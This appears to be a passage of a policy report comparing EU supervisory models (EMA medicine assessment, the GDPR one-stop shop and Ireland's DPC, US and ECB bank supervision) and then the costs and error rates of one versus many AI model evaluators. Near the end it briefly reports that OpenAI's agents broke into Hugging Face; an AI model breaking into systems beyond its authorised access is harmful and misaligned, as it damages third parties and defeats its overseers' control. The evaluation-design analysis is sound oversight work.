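The number of medicines with a new active substance was almost the same in 2025 as in 2023. The increase came from the other medicines, which are largely generics and biosimilars. The 2025 list includes many versions of denosumab, a medicine for bone loss, and the later ones were presumably much easier to assess than a new antibody.

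EMA also adopted seven negative opinions in 2025, including the one on Rezurock, and companies withdrew 20 applications before the committee gave an opinion. Of the applications that concluded that year, about 79% succeeded, 15% were withdrawn and 5% received a negative opinion. Counting only the refusals makes EMA look more lenient than it is, because companies withdrew most of the 20 applications when their data weren't good enough.

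### Review times compared with the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the obvious comparison because it assesses many of the same medicines with its own reviewers. Technopolis Group's *Study in support of the evaluation and impact assessment* (2023), which the Commission paid for, found that EMA's average assessment was shorter than the FDA's until 2015 and longer afterwards. But *Regulatory Review of New Therapeutic Agents* (Downing, Zhang and Ross, 2017) found that the FDA was already faster for medicines approved between 2011 and 2015, with a median total review time of 306 days compared with 383 at EMA. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the studies measured different periods, since EMA looks much faster if the count leaves out the time when the assessment clock is stopped and the time the Commission takes to decide.

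In 2025 the whole procedure took 421 days on average, down from 434 the year before. The clock stopped for an average of 159 days while companies answered questions, so EMA and the Commission used roughly 262 of the 277 days the law allows them. The new law will cut their limits by 51 days. If companies answered no faster than now, the average would fall to about 370 days, close to the FDA's target of 12 months from submission for a standard new drug.

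The FDA also gives more than half of its new drugs a faster priority review in a typical year. In 2025 only three of the EMA's 104 recommendations followed an accelerated assessment. These took 209 days in total, about half the usual time. Some of the gap between the agencies therefore reflects how often they use faster reviews, rather than the need to coordinate 27 countries.

Coordination also has drawbacks. Companies told Technopolis that they preferred to apply in America first, partly because they could discuss their plans more directly with the FDA and partly because a complex product might have to go through several EMA committees. The larger American market was probably at least as important. Technopolis also found that the share of FDA-approved substances that never received EMA approval had fallen over time.

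The reform answers the complaint about committees by cutting their number from five to two. DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, shows that the separate committees for children's medicines, rare diseases and advanced therapies will disappear. Their specialists will advise the two remaining committees through working parties. EMA expects this to free up experts and make the shorter time limit possible. EPTRI worries that EMA will lose its permanent expertise on children. Both could be right, because a specialist who is consulted only on request spends less time but may miss a problem nobody thought to ask about.

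### Safety problems after approval

Central assessment doesn't prevent serious mistakes. In June 2006 the Commission authorised rimonabant, a weight-loss drug, after a positive opinion from EMA's committee. A year later, the FDA's outside advisers unanimously recommended against approving it because of its psychiatric side effects, including suicidal thoughts. EMA recommended suspending the drug in October 2008. Two lead agencies and a full committee had reviewed the file and judged the risk acceptable if doctors avoided giving the drug to certain patients.

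One such case is little evidence of how often this happens. The best-known count is from the United States. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 32% later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's strongest) or a public safety alert. These problems were more common when the FDA had approved a drug close to its deadline, but less common when the review took under 200 days. This suggests that a deadline can push reviewers to finish a hard case too soon, but that speed is not dangerous in itself, since an easy case can be quick.

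These figures cannot show whether pooling makes the EMA safer than a single national agency. The most innovative medicines have had to use the central route since 1995, so no European agency has assessed a comparable group of medicines alone. The American figures come from a different system and partly reflect how hard the FDA looks for problems, because closer monitoring leads to more warnings.

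### When the UK left

Britain's departure from the EU tested how much the pool depended on one large agency. The UK had led or co-led the assessment of more than 370 centrally authorised medicines, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Redistributes Responsibility For 370 Drugs Currently Overseen By UK*. EMA's committees take almost two years to make that many appointments for new applications. Someone else had to take over monitoring all these medicines for side effects and assessing changes to them.

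EMA's *Redistribution of the UK centrally authorised product portfolio* (2018) sets out the plan. Where the UK had been rapporteur, the co-rapporteur's agency normally took over. If the UK had led on a diabetes medicine and Denmark had co-led, for example, Denmark became the lead. Denmark's co-lead role then went, where possible, to the agency whose expert had peer-reviewed the original assessment. EMA limited each agency to ten inherited lead roles and 15 co-lead roles so that the largest agencies wouldn't take everything. It assigned other medicines according to agencies' experience with similar products and invited bids for the rest.

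EMA finished the reallocation, and the system kept working. The agency recommended 84 medicines in 2018, 66 in 2019 and 97 in 2020. These totals depend heavily on how many applications companies submit, so the dip in 2019 is weak evidence that losing the UK had an effect. Assessment times are not much better evidence, because Technopolis found that they had been rising gradually since about 2010.

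Appointing two lead agencies very likely helped, because a second team already knew the file for most of the medicines. EMA also had time to prepare, since the UK gave notice in March 2017, two years before its planned exit, and British experts could brief their successors in the meantime. An agency would be harder to replace if it lost its staff suddenly or had the only experts in some field. The numbers also don't measure whether the new teams judged difficult cases as well as the British ones.

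Having to move its headquarters from London to Amsterdam in 2019 may have disrupted the EMA more than losing the UK agency did. The EMA lost experienced staff. To protect its assessments, it cut back other work, including the publication of clinical data, which it didn't restart until 2023. It still holds the lease on its old London offices, and its management board complained in 2026 that being a landlord outside the EU diverts resources to a job that isn't part of its legal mandate.

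### Fees, speed and secrecy

Critics argue that an agency can't be fully independent of an industry that provides nine tenths of its income. The new law's recitals state that EMA is a public authority despite its fees and that its impartiality needs protecting, but this is a statement of intent. The design of the fees is a better answer to the critics, because a company pays the same whether the committee approves or rejects its medicine, and a company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the EU can't choose a more lenient agency. The fees may still affect priorities. Work that companies pay for has a secure budget, while research that no company wants, such as a comparison of two rival medicines, has to compete for the small public contribution.

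The pressure for speed comes from patients and governments as well as companies. Industry called the cut to 180 days "encouraging steps", according to Health Policy Watch's *EU clinches pharma reform*. But faster access may mean weaker evidence. Davis, Naci and colleagues (2017), in *Availability of evidence of benefits on overall survival and quality of life of cancer drugs*, examined 68 uses of cancer drugs that the EMA approved between 2009 and 2013. For 39 of them, there was no evidence at approval that patients lived longer or better, and for 33 there was still none at least three years later.

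EMA's defenders reply that patients with advanced cancer can't wait years for survival data. Many trials therefore measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size, in the hope that it predicts survival. This risk is reasonable if somebody later checks whether the prediction was right, but the study suggests that this often didn't happen. Under the new law, the authorisation can require the company to prove the benefit afterwards if it is very uncertain whether the early measure predicts it. The committee will also be able to end an assessment early if the data are too immature and the company doesn't fix them in time. Both powers could offset some of the pressure if the committee is willing to use them.

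The critics have largely won the argument on secrecy. In 2007 two Danish researchers, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, asked EMA for the trial reports on two slimming drugs, including rimonabant. EMA refused, saying it had to protect the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, and EMA agreed to release the reports in 2010. By then rimonabant had been off the market for more than a year. EMA now publishes its assessment reports with confidential details removed, and in 2014 it adopted a policy of publishing clinical trial reports without waiting for a request. It suspended that policy for a long time after moving to Amsterdam, which suggests that transparency is one of the first things the agency cuts when it is short of staff.

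### Advising a company and assessing its product

EMA also advises companies on trial design, and received 647 requests for advice in 2025. A company might ask whether to compare its antibody with chemotherapy or a placebo, and how long to follow patients. Good advice can prevent a trial that would expose patients to risk without producing useful evidence. But an expert who has recommended a trial design may find it hard to say two years later that the design was inadequate. The company will also have had private discussions with someone who might lead the assessment of its medicine.

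The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into this in 2017 and closed it in 2019. The Ombudsman recommended that, as far as possible, experts who had led the advice on a medicine should not lead its assessment, and that EMA should publish more about the advice it gives. EMA had argued that the committee as a whole decides and that experts in some fields are scarce. The committee's role only partly answers the concern, since the rapporteurs write the reports that everyone else relies on.

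Under EMA's appointment rules, revised in February 2025, a rapporteur (lead assessor) must in principle not have coordinated the scientific advice on the same medicine. EMA can make an exception if nobody else has comparable expertise, but only for one of the two rapporteurs. The rule applies to the individual committee member. As written, it doesn't stop one official at the Swedish agency from coordinating the advice and a colleague there from leading the assessment.

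The same revision deals with conflicts involving a whole agency in reviews of medicines already on the market. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled for August Wolff, a German manufacturer, in a dispute over restrictions on its oestrogen cream. The lead assessor in the EU review worked for the German medicines agency, which had asked for the review and was in a court case with the company over the same cream. The Court held that this arrangement left room for legitimate doubt about the assessor's impartiality, though it did not find that the assessor was biased. EMA must now consider whether a nominee's agency has already taken a decision on the matter under review or been involved in court proceedings over it.

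Stricter rules make it harder to find experts where few people know a subject well. Europe may have only a handful of specialists in a rare childhood disease, and many of them will have worked on the trials. The recitals of the new law suggest a compromise in which such experts can give observations before the assessment is finished but take no direct part in the discussion or decision.

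## Supervision by a firm's home country: data protection and banking

Home-country supervision leaves the whole case to one national authority, unlike the centralised procedure for medicines. EU data protection law has used a version of this approach for companies that operate across borders since 2018, and euro-area countries supervised their largest banks in much the same way until 2014.

### The one-stop shop

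The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its "one-stop shop" gives each company a lead authority in the country of its main EU establishment, which is usually where it makes decisions about data. Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X run their European business from Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for all of them.

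Suppose a woman in Lisbon complains that a social network based in Dublin has misused her data. The case then goes through these steps:

1. The Portuguese authority forwards the complaint to the DPC and remains her point of contact.
2. The DPC investigates and writes a draft decision. The GDPR sets no deadline for this.
3. Other authorities concerned have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the DPC accepts an objection, it circulates a new draft and they have two more weeks.
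4. If the DPC rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities. The Board has up to two months to decide by a two-thirds majority, and after that a simple majority is enough.
5. The DPC has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

Countries can therefore settle a dispute within about five months of the first draft, and most of the delay comes before that draft is issued.

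The Board can also order a lead authority to investigate further. It did so in 2022 in cases about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and the DPC sued, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers. The EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

A company's choice of headquarters can change which authorities may act against it. When Italy issued its emergency order against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had no EU establishment, so any national authority could act alone. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Dublin subsidiary responsible for European users' data. An authority issuing a similar order today would normally have to show that the matter was urgent, and the order could last no more than three months.

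Home-country supervision therefore already applies to one part of AI development. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models and was still gathering information at the end of the year.

### Ireland's caseload and delays

By the end of 2025 the DPC had been the lead authority for 1,927 cross-border complaints, two thirds of which came through authorities in other countries. It had concluded 1,519 of them. In 2025 it received 315 and concluded 208, so the backlog grew by about 100. Amicable settlements accounted for 163 of the 208. A settlement can get someone their data quickly, but it doesn't establish whether the company broke the law.

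The DPC also had 53 cross-border inquiries open. It issued seven final decisions in cross-border cases in 2025, but only one, against TikTok, concluded a large-scale inquiry.

Several of the cases that ended in 2026 had taken more than six years:

| Case | Lead or sole authority | Start | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder, handling of users' data requests | Ireland | January 2020 | November 2026 | €11 million |
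| Google, location data | Ireland | 2020 | September 2026 | €403 million |
| Uber, drivers' data | Netherlands | 2020 (complaint) | August 2026 | €825 million |
| Irish health service, ransomware attack on a hospital | Ireland (domestic case) | October 2019 | June 2026 | €300,000 |
| Irish health service, insecure paper records | Ireland (domestic case) | May 2024 | August 2026 | €645,000 |

The two hospital cases described on the Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s news page are a useful comparison because they involved no multinational company and no other country's authority. The ransomware case still took almost as long as the Tinder one. The DPC finished its inquiry reports in March 2021 but didn't issue a draft decision until December 2025. The one-stop shop and a wish to please technology companies can't explain that gap, so the more likely reasons are a shortage of staff or the DPC's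 own priorities. The paper-records case took just over two years, even with 12 site inspections, which suggests that newer cases may move faster.

The Uber case shows that long delays also occur outside Ireland. It began with a complaint to the French authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. MLex's *Uber's €825m GDPR fine follows cooperation between Dutch, French privacy watchdogs* (2026) reports that French officials helped the Dutch with inspections and evidence before reviewing the draft.

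### Drafts that other countries overturned

In several early cases, other authorities thought the draft decisions of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) were too mild, and the Board largely agreed. The proposed fines below come from the Board's published decisions, and the final fines come from the DPC's list.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–€275,000 | €450,000 |
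| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, targeted advertising (2022) | €46–59 million | €390 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

The Board and the DPC disagreed about the law as well as about fines. In the advertising cases, the DPC had accepted that Meta could rely on its contract with users as a legal basis for targeted advertising, and the Board overruled it. In the transfer case, the DPC wanted to order Meta to stop the transfers but considered a fine unnecessary. The Board required one, and it is still the largest under the GDPR.

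These are the cases in which authorities disagreed most, so they exaggerate how often Ireland differed from the others. The DPC's €530 million decision against TikTok in 2025 went through without a dispute at the Board. The DPC may have become stricter, or it may have learned what its counterparts will accept, but the result for users is much the same either way.

### Fines that nobody has paid

By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Under Irish law, a fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, and the DPC can't collect it during an appeal. Of the 12 fines above €5 million on the DPC's list in April 2026, 11 were under appeal, and Meta had paid the other, a €17 million fine.

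Courts can also delay orders to change a practice. In April 2025 the DPC told TikTok to bring its transfers of data to China into line with the GDPR within six months or suspend them. The High Court put the order on hold in November, and the Supreme Court kept it on hold in April 2026. In June the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law but told the DPC to reconsider its corrective measures, as Halpin reports in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*. The DPC was still reconsidering them more than a year after its original decision.

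Companies sometimes go to court before the regulator makes a final decision. Meta challenged a preliminary draft decision on a 2018 complaint; the draft proposed fines of up to €430 million. The High Court rejected the challenge in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026).

### The critics and the DPC's reply

Privacy groups such as noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties have argued for years that Ireland is too slow and too lenient. In 2021 the European Parliament called on the Commission to open infringement proceedings against Ireland. Critics also point out that Ireland depends on the companies it supervises. Meta's main Irish unit alone had a corporation tax charge of €478 million in its latest accounts, according to The Irish Times' *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn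 to deal with data breach fines* (2026). That is about 16 times the DPC's budget for 2025. In 2025 the government appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked in public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, as a commissioner. Critics saw this as further evidence that the DPC was too close to the industry.

These facts show a motive for leniency, but they aren't evidence that anyone acted on it. Ireland also has a financial motive to be strict, because the fines go to its treasury. The DPC receives none of the money, so it can't increase its budget by being strict or lenient.

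The DPC says most of its unpaid fines are under appeal and that it can't collect them until the courts decide. It also emphasises prevention, saying that supervisory contacts let it raise concerns before a company starts using people's data. In 2025 it had 352 such contacts directly related to multinational technology companies. Outsiders can't easily check how much these contacts achieved, but the record on fines is easier to check. CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) found that nine of the ten largest GDPR fines came from Ireland, before the Dutch decision on Uber, and that Ireland's fines made up about two thirds of the European total. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that Ireland doesn't enforce the law at all, but they don't show that it is strict, because a country that hosts so many of the largest companies should have a large share.

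Sweeney said in April 2026 that finishing "legacy" cases was a priority (Newman, 2026, *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says*). The Google and Tinder decisions followed later that year.

### The 2025 regulation on cross-border cases

The EU responded to the delays by adopting a regulation on procedure in November 2025. It replaces countries' differing criteria for whether a complaint is admissible with common ones, and gives complainants and companies clearer rights to be heard. According to Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*, negotiators agreed to limit investigations to 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases, and simple cases to 12 months in total.

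The new rules apply from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox (2025). They set a deadline for the step that had none under the GDPR, and the change could be large, because the Tinder inquiry took about three times the new maximum of 27 months. But they don't give the DPC more staff or shorten Irish appeals, and a lead authority that rushes to meet a deadline may write decisions that are easier to overturn in court.

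### Two supervisors at the same bank

It is hard to tell from the Irish record how lenient a home authority is, because no other authority independently investigates the same company. American banking provides a better test because state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of these banks the two take turns examining them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to compare supervisors who apply identical rules to the same bank.

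The supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loan quality, management and other aspects of its health. Suppose a small bank in Ohio gets its rating from the state this year and from a federal agency next year. The law fixes the schedule in advance, so the bank can't choose the more lenient supervisor and the federal agency can't pick only the weaker banks. If the ratings are consistently worse in federal years, the change of supervisor is very likely the reason. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, inspected every 12 or 18 months, from 1996 to 2010.

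Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors, who took turns with them, partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits. Federal supervisors probably made banks admit losses that they could otherwise have postponed, since the loans themselves are unlikely to have worsened so quickly.

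The researchers considered three explanations for the states' leniency:

- State supervisors may care more about the local economy. A downgrade can make a bank cut its lending, which hurts local firms. The researchers found support for this.
- They may have less money or less capable staff. The evidence supported this to some extent.
- They may be serving their own interests, for example by hoping for a job at a bank they supervise (the "revolving door"). The researchers found no support for this.

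In a working paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) suggested that industry influence could explain some of the differences between states. In the next year's version (2013), they found no support for corruption as an explanation. People who cite the study as evidence that companies capture local regulators are therefore relying on a claim that the researchers later dropped.

Leniency seems to have done harm. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures and more banks in trouble, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on ratings, because the rotation doesn't determine which states are lenient. A weak local economy could make supervisors more lenient and also cause more banks to fail.

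The study is relevant to the Irish debate because it shows that a home authority can be too lenient without being corrupt if its officials give more weight to local jobs and firms than to people elsewhere who bear part of the risk. It is uncertain how well this applies to Dublin, since small American banks have little in common with Meta.

### Why the euro area moved its largest banks to the ECB

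European banks once expanded abroad largely under the supervision of their home country. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, used an online branch called Icesave to take deposits from several hundred thousand savers in Britain and the Netherlands. Iceland's authority supervised the branch. When the bank collapsed in October 2008, Iceland's deposit insurance couldn't cover the losses, and the British and Dutch governments had to compensate savers.

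The euro crisis then made weak supervision expensive for other governments too. Spain's rescue of Bankia, a bank it had created by merging savings banks, cost more than €20 billion and contributed to its request for European loans in 2012. Countries that might have to pay for each other's banks wanted common supervision first. In June 2012 euro-area leaders agreed that their rescue fund could put money directly into banks only once a common supervisor existed.

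The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's larger banks in November 2014. It now directly supervises a little over 100 banking groups, which hold more than 80% of the area's banking assets, while national authorities still supervise the smaller banks. Before the handover, the ECB and national authorities examined the books of 130 banks and found that the banks had overvalued their assets by about €48 billion and that 25 of them had too little capital. Some of this came from applying a single definition of a bad loan for the first time, so not all of it reflects national leniency.

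Each large bank has a joint supervisory team with staff from the ECB and the national authorities. An ECB official, usually from a different country than the bank, leads the team and moves on after a few years to avoid becoming too close to the bank. National staff know the local law, the language and the bank's history. The team prepares decisions for a board on which every participating country has a seat, and the ECB's Governing Council formally adopts them.

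The ECB's use of national supervisors keeps their expertise but also some of the problems of national supervision. The European Court of Auditors warned in 2016 that the ECB depended heavily on national staff for inspections at banks. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2021) shows in a theoretical model that local supervisors may collect less information if someone else makes the decisions, so a strict central supervisor can know too little about the banks.

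Most research on the period after 2014 finds that supervision became stricter. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared German banks that lent to the same firm. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital for these loans than banks that remained under national supervision. National supervisors had favoured larger banks, and the ECB removed much of that advantage. But the banks' risk models became less informative, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that the ECB didn't supervise directly.

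Strict supervision also had a drawback. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe*, found that banks about to come under the ECB reduced lending more than other banks did, apparently to strengthen their capital before its first examination. Whether the supervision was too strict depends on how many of the forgone loans would have gone bad.

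### Malta and the crypto licence

The EU brought back home-country supervision for crypto-asset firms. Since December 2024, a firm licensed in one member state has been able to serve customers in all of them. Malta, which had regulated crypto firms under its own law since 2018, issued several licences within weeks.

In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national securities regulators, published a peer review of how Malta had licensed one such firm, which it didn't name. The reviewers found that the Maltese authority had enough staff and good expertise. But it had granted the licence before resolving some important issues, and the reviewers concluded that its assessment should have been more thorough. They rated the licensing process as only partially meeting expectations.

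This case shows that a well-staffed authority can still approve a firm too readily. It doesn't show that Malta's other licences were weak, because it is a single case that ESMA didn't select at random. ESMA could recommend that Malta look again at the unresolved issues, but it had no power to withdraw the licence. In September the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly, and in December the Commission proposed that ESMA directly supervise the whole sector.

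### Leniency, lack of resources and slow procedure

A home authority is lenient if it has the evidence and staff it needs but demands less than the countries affected would. A larger budget won't make it stricter. The remedy is either to let another body decide, as the euro area did with its large banks, or to let other countries overrule the home authority, as they did through the Board with Ireland's early draft decisions. Overruling is less disruptive, but it works only if the other authorities know enough about the case to object.

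The Board can raise a proposed fine, but it can't vote on a draft that nobody has had time to write. An authority that lacks resources needs help instead. More money would help, as would investigators from other countries, like the French officials in the Uber case. There is reason to expect home authorities to be underfunded. Irish taxpayers, for example, paid for the DPC's 295 staff and €29 million budget in 2025, although most of the people it protects from companies based in Dublin live elsewhere. The ECB avoids this problem by charging the banks it supervises.

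Slow procedures can make even a strict, well-funded authority ineffective. The 2025 regulation should shorten investigations, but a company with a good legal team can still delay a fine for years in court. Moving supervision to Brussels wouldn't prevent appeals. The rules on payment could make a larger difference, because an appeal against a Commission fine doesn't automatically suspend it. Companies normally have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while the EU courts decide. Ireland could probably adopt a similar rule without giving up supervision of any company.

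## One team of evaluators or many: costs and errors

Data protection authorities work largely from documents, but evaluating an AI model also means running experiments on it. A tester might ask the model to break into a practice computer network and then study everything it tried. This work requires specialists, computing power and secure premises, which cost Malta about as much as they cost Germany, so member states have a strong reason to share one team. But a single team won't necessarily make fewer mistakes, because no other team would catch what it misses.

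### What each team needs

Suppose, for illustration, that a capable team needs 40 people, including engineers to build the tests, statisticians to interpret the results, and specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Full teams in all 27 member states would need 1,080 people, about 20 times the 53 posts the Commission estimated for its new tasks under the Omnibus. If European governments could hire only 120 suitable people, they could staff three full teams or 27 teams of four or five. A team of four might have no biologist, though it could still do useful narrow work, such as testing models in its own language.

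Every team also has to protect its confidential information. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it has increased its spending on security. If 27 evaluators had access to unreleased models, attackers could look for the least secure evaluator.

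The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on companies to give it access to new models, and they may not cooperate. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the institute might not get to test the two companies' latest models. The Commission, by contrast, has a legal right to access. If 27 national authorities had the same right, providers would have to respond to requests from all of them.

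Separate evaluations by 27 national teams could be a lot of work for a provider. Some tests need a version of the model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, temporarily relaxed some protections when they tested each other's models, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Someone at the provider has to set up that access, explain the model and check the results for errors. If one evaluation takes ten working days of an engineer's time, 27 take 270, which is more than a working year. OpenAI could easily spare that time, but a small European developer might not be able to, especially if it had to repeat the process for every major release.

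### The price of a frontier evaluation

Most published cost figures come from research benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), and tests for dangerous capabilities may cost more or less. *AutoformBench* (2026) ran nine models, including Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 341 tasks that involve writing advanced mathematics in a form a computer can check. This cost $125,606, about 62% of which went on failed attempts. More than half of the total went on the 125 tasks that at most one model solved. Safety evaluators also face high costs for hard tasks, because the hardest things a model can do are often the ones that matter most. If 27 authorities each ran this benchmark, they would together spend about $3.4 million on one subject.

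Repeating a test makes the result more reliable but multiplies the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research project spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once, and that eight runs would cost about $320,000. On one benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency across eight runs. Researchers can shrink older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but the best reduction so far for tests of AI agents is about 3.5-fold.

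A cheap evaluation can also underestimate what a model can do. Evaluators limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could do cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), which presents a tool that saves money by ending a test once its result is precise enough.

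Investigations after an incident can cost even more. METR used $400,000 worth of tokens to examine how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the tokens. METR therefore depended on the company it was investigating for part of its budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that limited capacity may force the organization to measure some models late or skip them.

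*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. At $5 million each, 27 national programmes would cost $135 million a year, which the EU could afford, since the EMA's budget alone is about €600 million. The shortage of people who know how to use the computers is therefore a stronger argument for pooling than the cost of computing.

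### Landau's case for duplication

The classic defence of duplication in government is the political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It begins with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau argues that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and that public administration should learn from this instead of treating every overlap as waste.

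Landau relied on a simple result from engineering. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. A third circuit makes it one in a thousand. Unreliable parts can therefore make a reliable whole, as long as their failures are independent. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) also quotes his warning that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. This is perhaps the more important point for AI, because a second evaluation can reveal that the first was wrong as well as serve as a backup.

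Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier work on redundancy treated agencies' actions as fixed, although agencies choose how hard to work. An evaluator may check less carefully if it expects two others to look as well. But evaluators would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit of having three. If one careful evaluator misses a danger 30% of the time, three independent evaluators are more likely to all miss it only if each misses it more than 67% of the time.

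Duplication can also leave nobody with an overall view. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of American courts that use software to predict reoffending. Each state chooses its own tools, so a bad one can't compromise courts nationwide, but no authority monitors how the tools perform across states.

### One approval or several

The effect of extra evaluators depends on who has to agree before a release. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Raj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1986) compares two rules for approving projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a project rejected by one evaluator can go to the next. If each of two independent evaluators approves a certain kind of project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with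 probability 2p − p². A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

Suppose an AI model has a dangerous capability, and each evaluator misses it with probability 0.3. With one evaluator, the model passes 30% of the time. If three independent evaluators test it and any of them can block release, it passes only when all three miss the capability, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If the provider can try all three and needs only one clearance, the model passes when at least one evaluator misses the capability, which happens 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of the time, more than twice as often as with a single evaluator.

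Separate national decisions can have nearly the same effect as a rule that one clearance is enough, because copies of a downloadable model don't stay in the country that cleared it. Under home-country supervision, a provider that chooses its supervisor without knowing anything about it faces one evaluator and passes 30% of the time. But if the provider could tell in advance which of the three authorities would miss the capability, its chance of passing would also be 65.7%. Forum shopping is therefore dangerous even if every authority is equally competent on average.

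Giving every evaluator a veto also blocks more safe models. If each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, three evaluators will block it 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time, and twenty-seven will block it 94% of the time.

### Majority voting and a shared flaw

Letting the majority decide seems a sensible compromise. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is independently right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With the numbers above, a majority vote among three teams misses the dangerous capability 21.6% of the time, and a majority vote among 27 misses it 1.4% of the time.

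This is the jury theorem, and it works in reverse if each voter is usually wrong: adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Some capabilities may be so hard to find that each evaluator detects them only 40% of the time. A majority of three detects them 35% of the time, and a majority of 27 only about 14%. Majority voting is therefore a poor rule for unusual dangers, where one team may have found something that the others didn't know how to look for.

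All of these results assume that evaluators make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a shared flaw in method makes all three miss the capability with probability 0.2. To keep each evaluator's total at 0.3, each must miss the capability with probability 0.125 when the flaw is absent, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. All three then miss it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20.2%. Measuring one evaluator's error rate would not reveal the flaw, because each still misses the capability 30% of the time.

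| Rule | Dangerous model passes, independent errors | Dangerous model passes, shared flaw | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Any of three can block | 2.7% | 20.2% | 27.1% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| One clearance of three is enough | 65.7% | 46.4% | 0.1% |

The number of evaluators matters less than whether they make the same mistakes and the rule for combining their findings. Adding evaluators can't bring the 20.2% below 20% as long as they all share the flaw, and it can make things much worse if the provider needs approval from only one of them.

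Sah and Stiglitz found that the better of their two rules depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one model in 20 is dangerous, three independent vetoes are better than one evaluator when releasing a dangerous model does at least 12 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. With the shared flaw, the harm must be at least 33 times as great. The harm from releasing a model that could help someone attack hospitals seems to exceed both thresholds, but a single evaluator is probably enough for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

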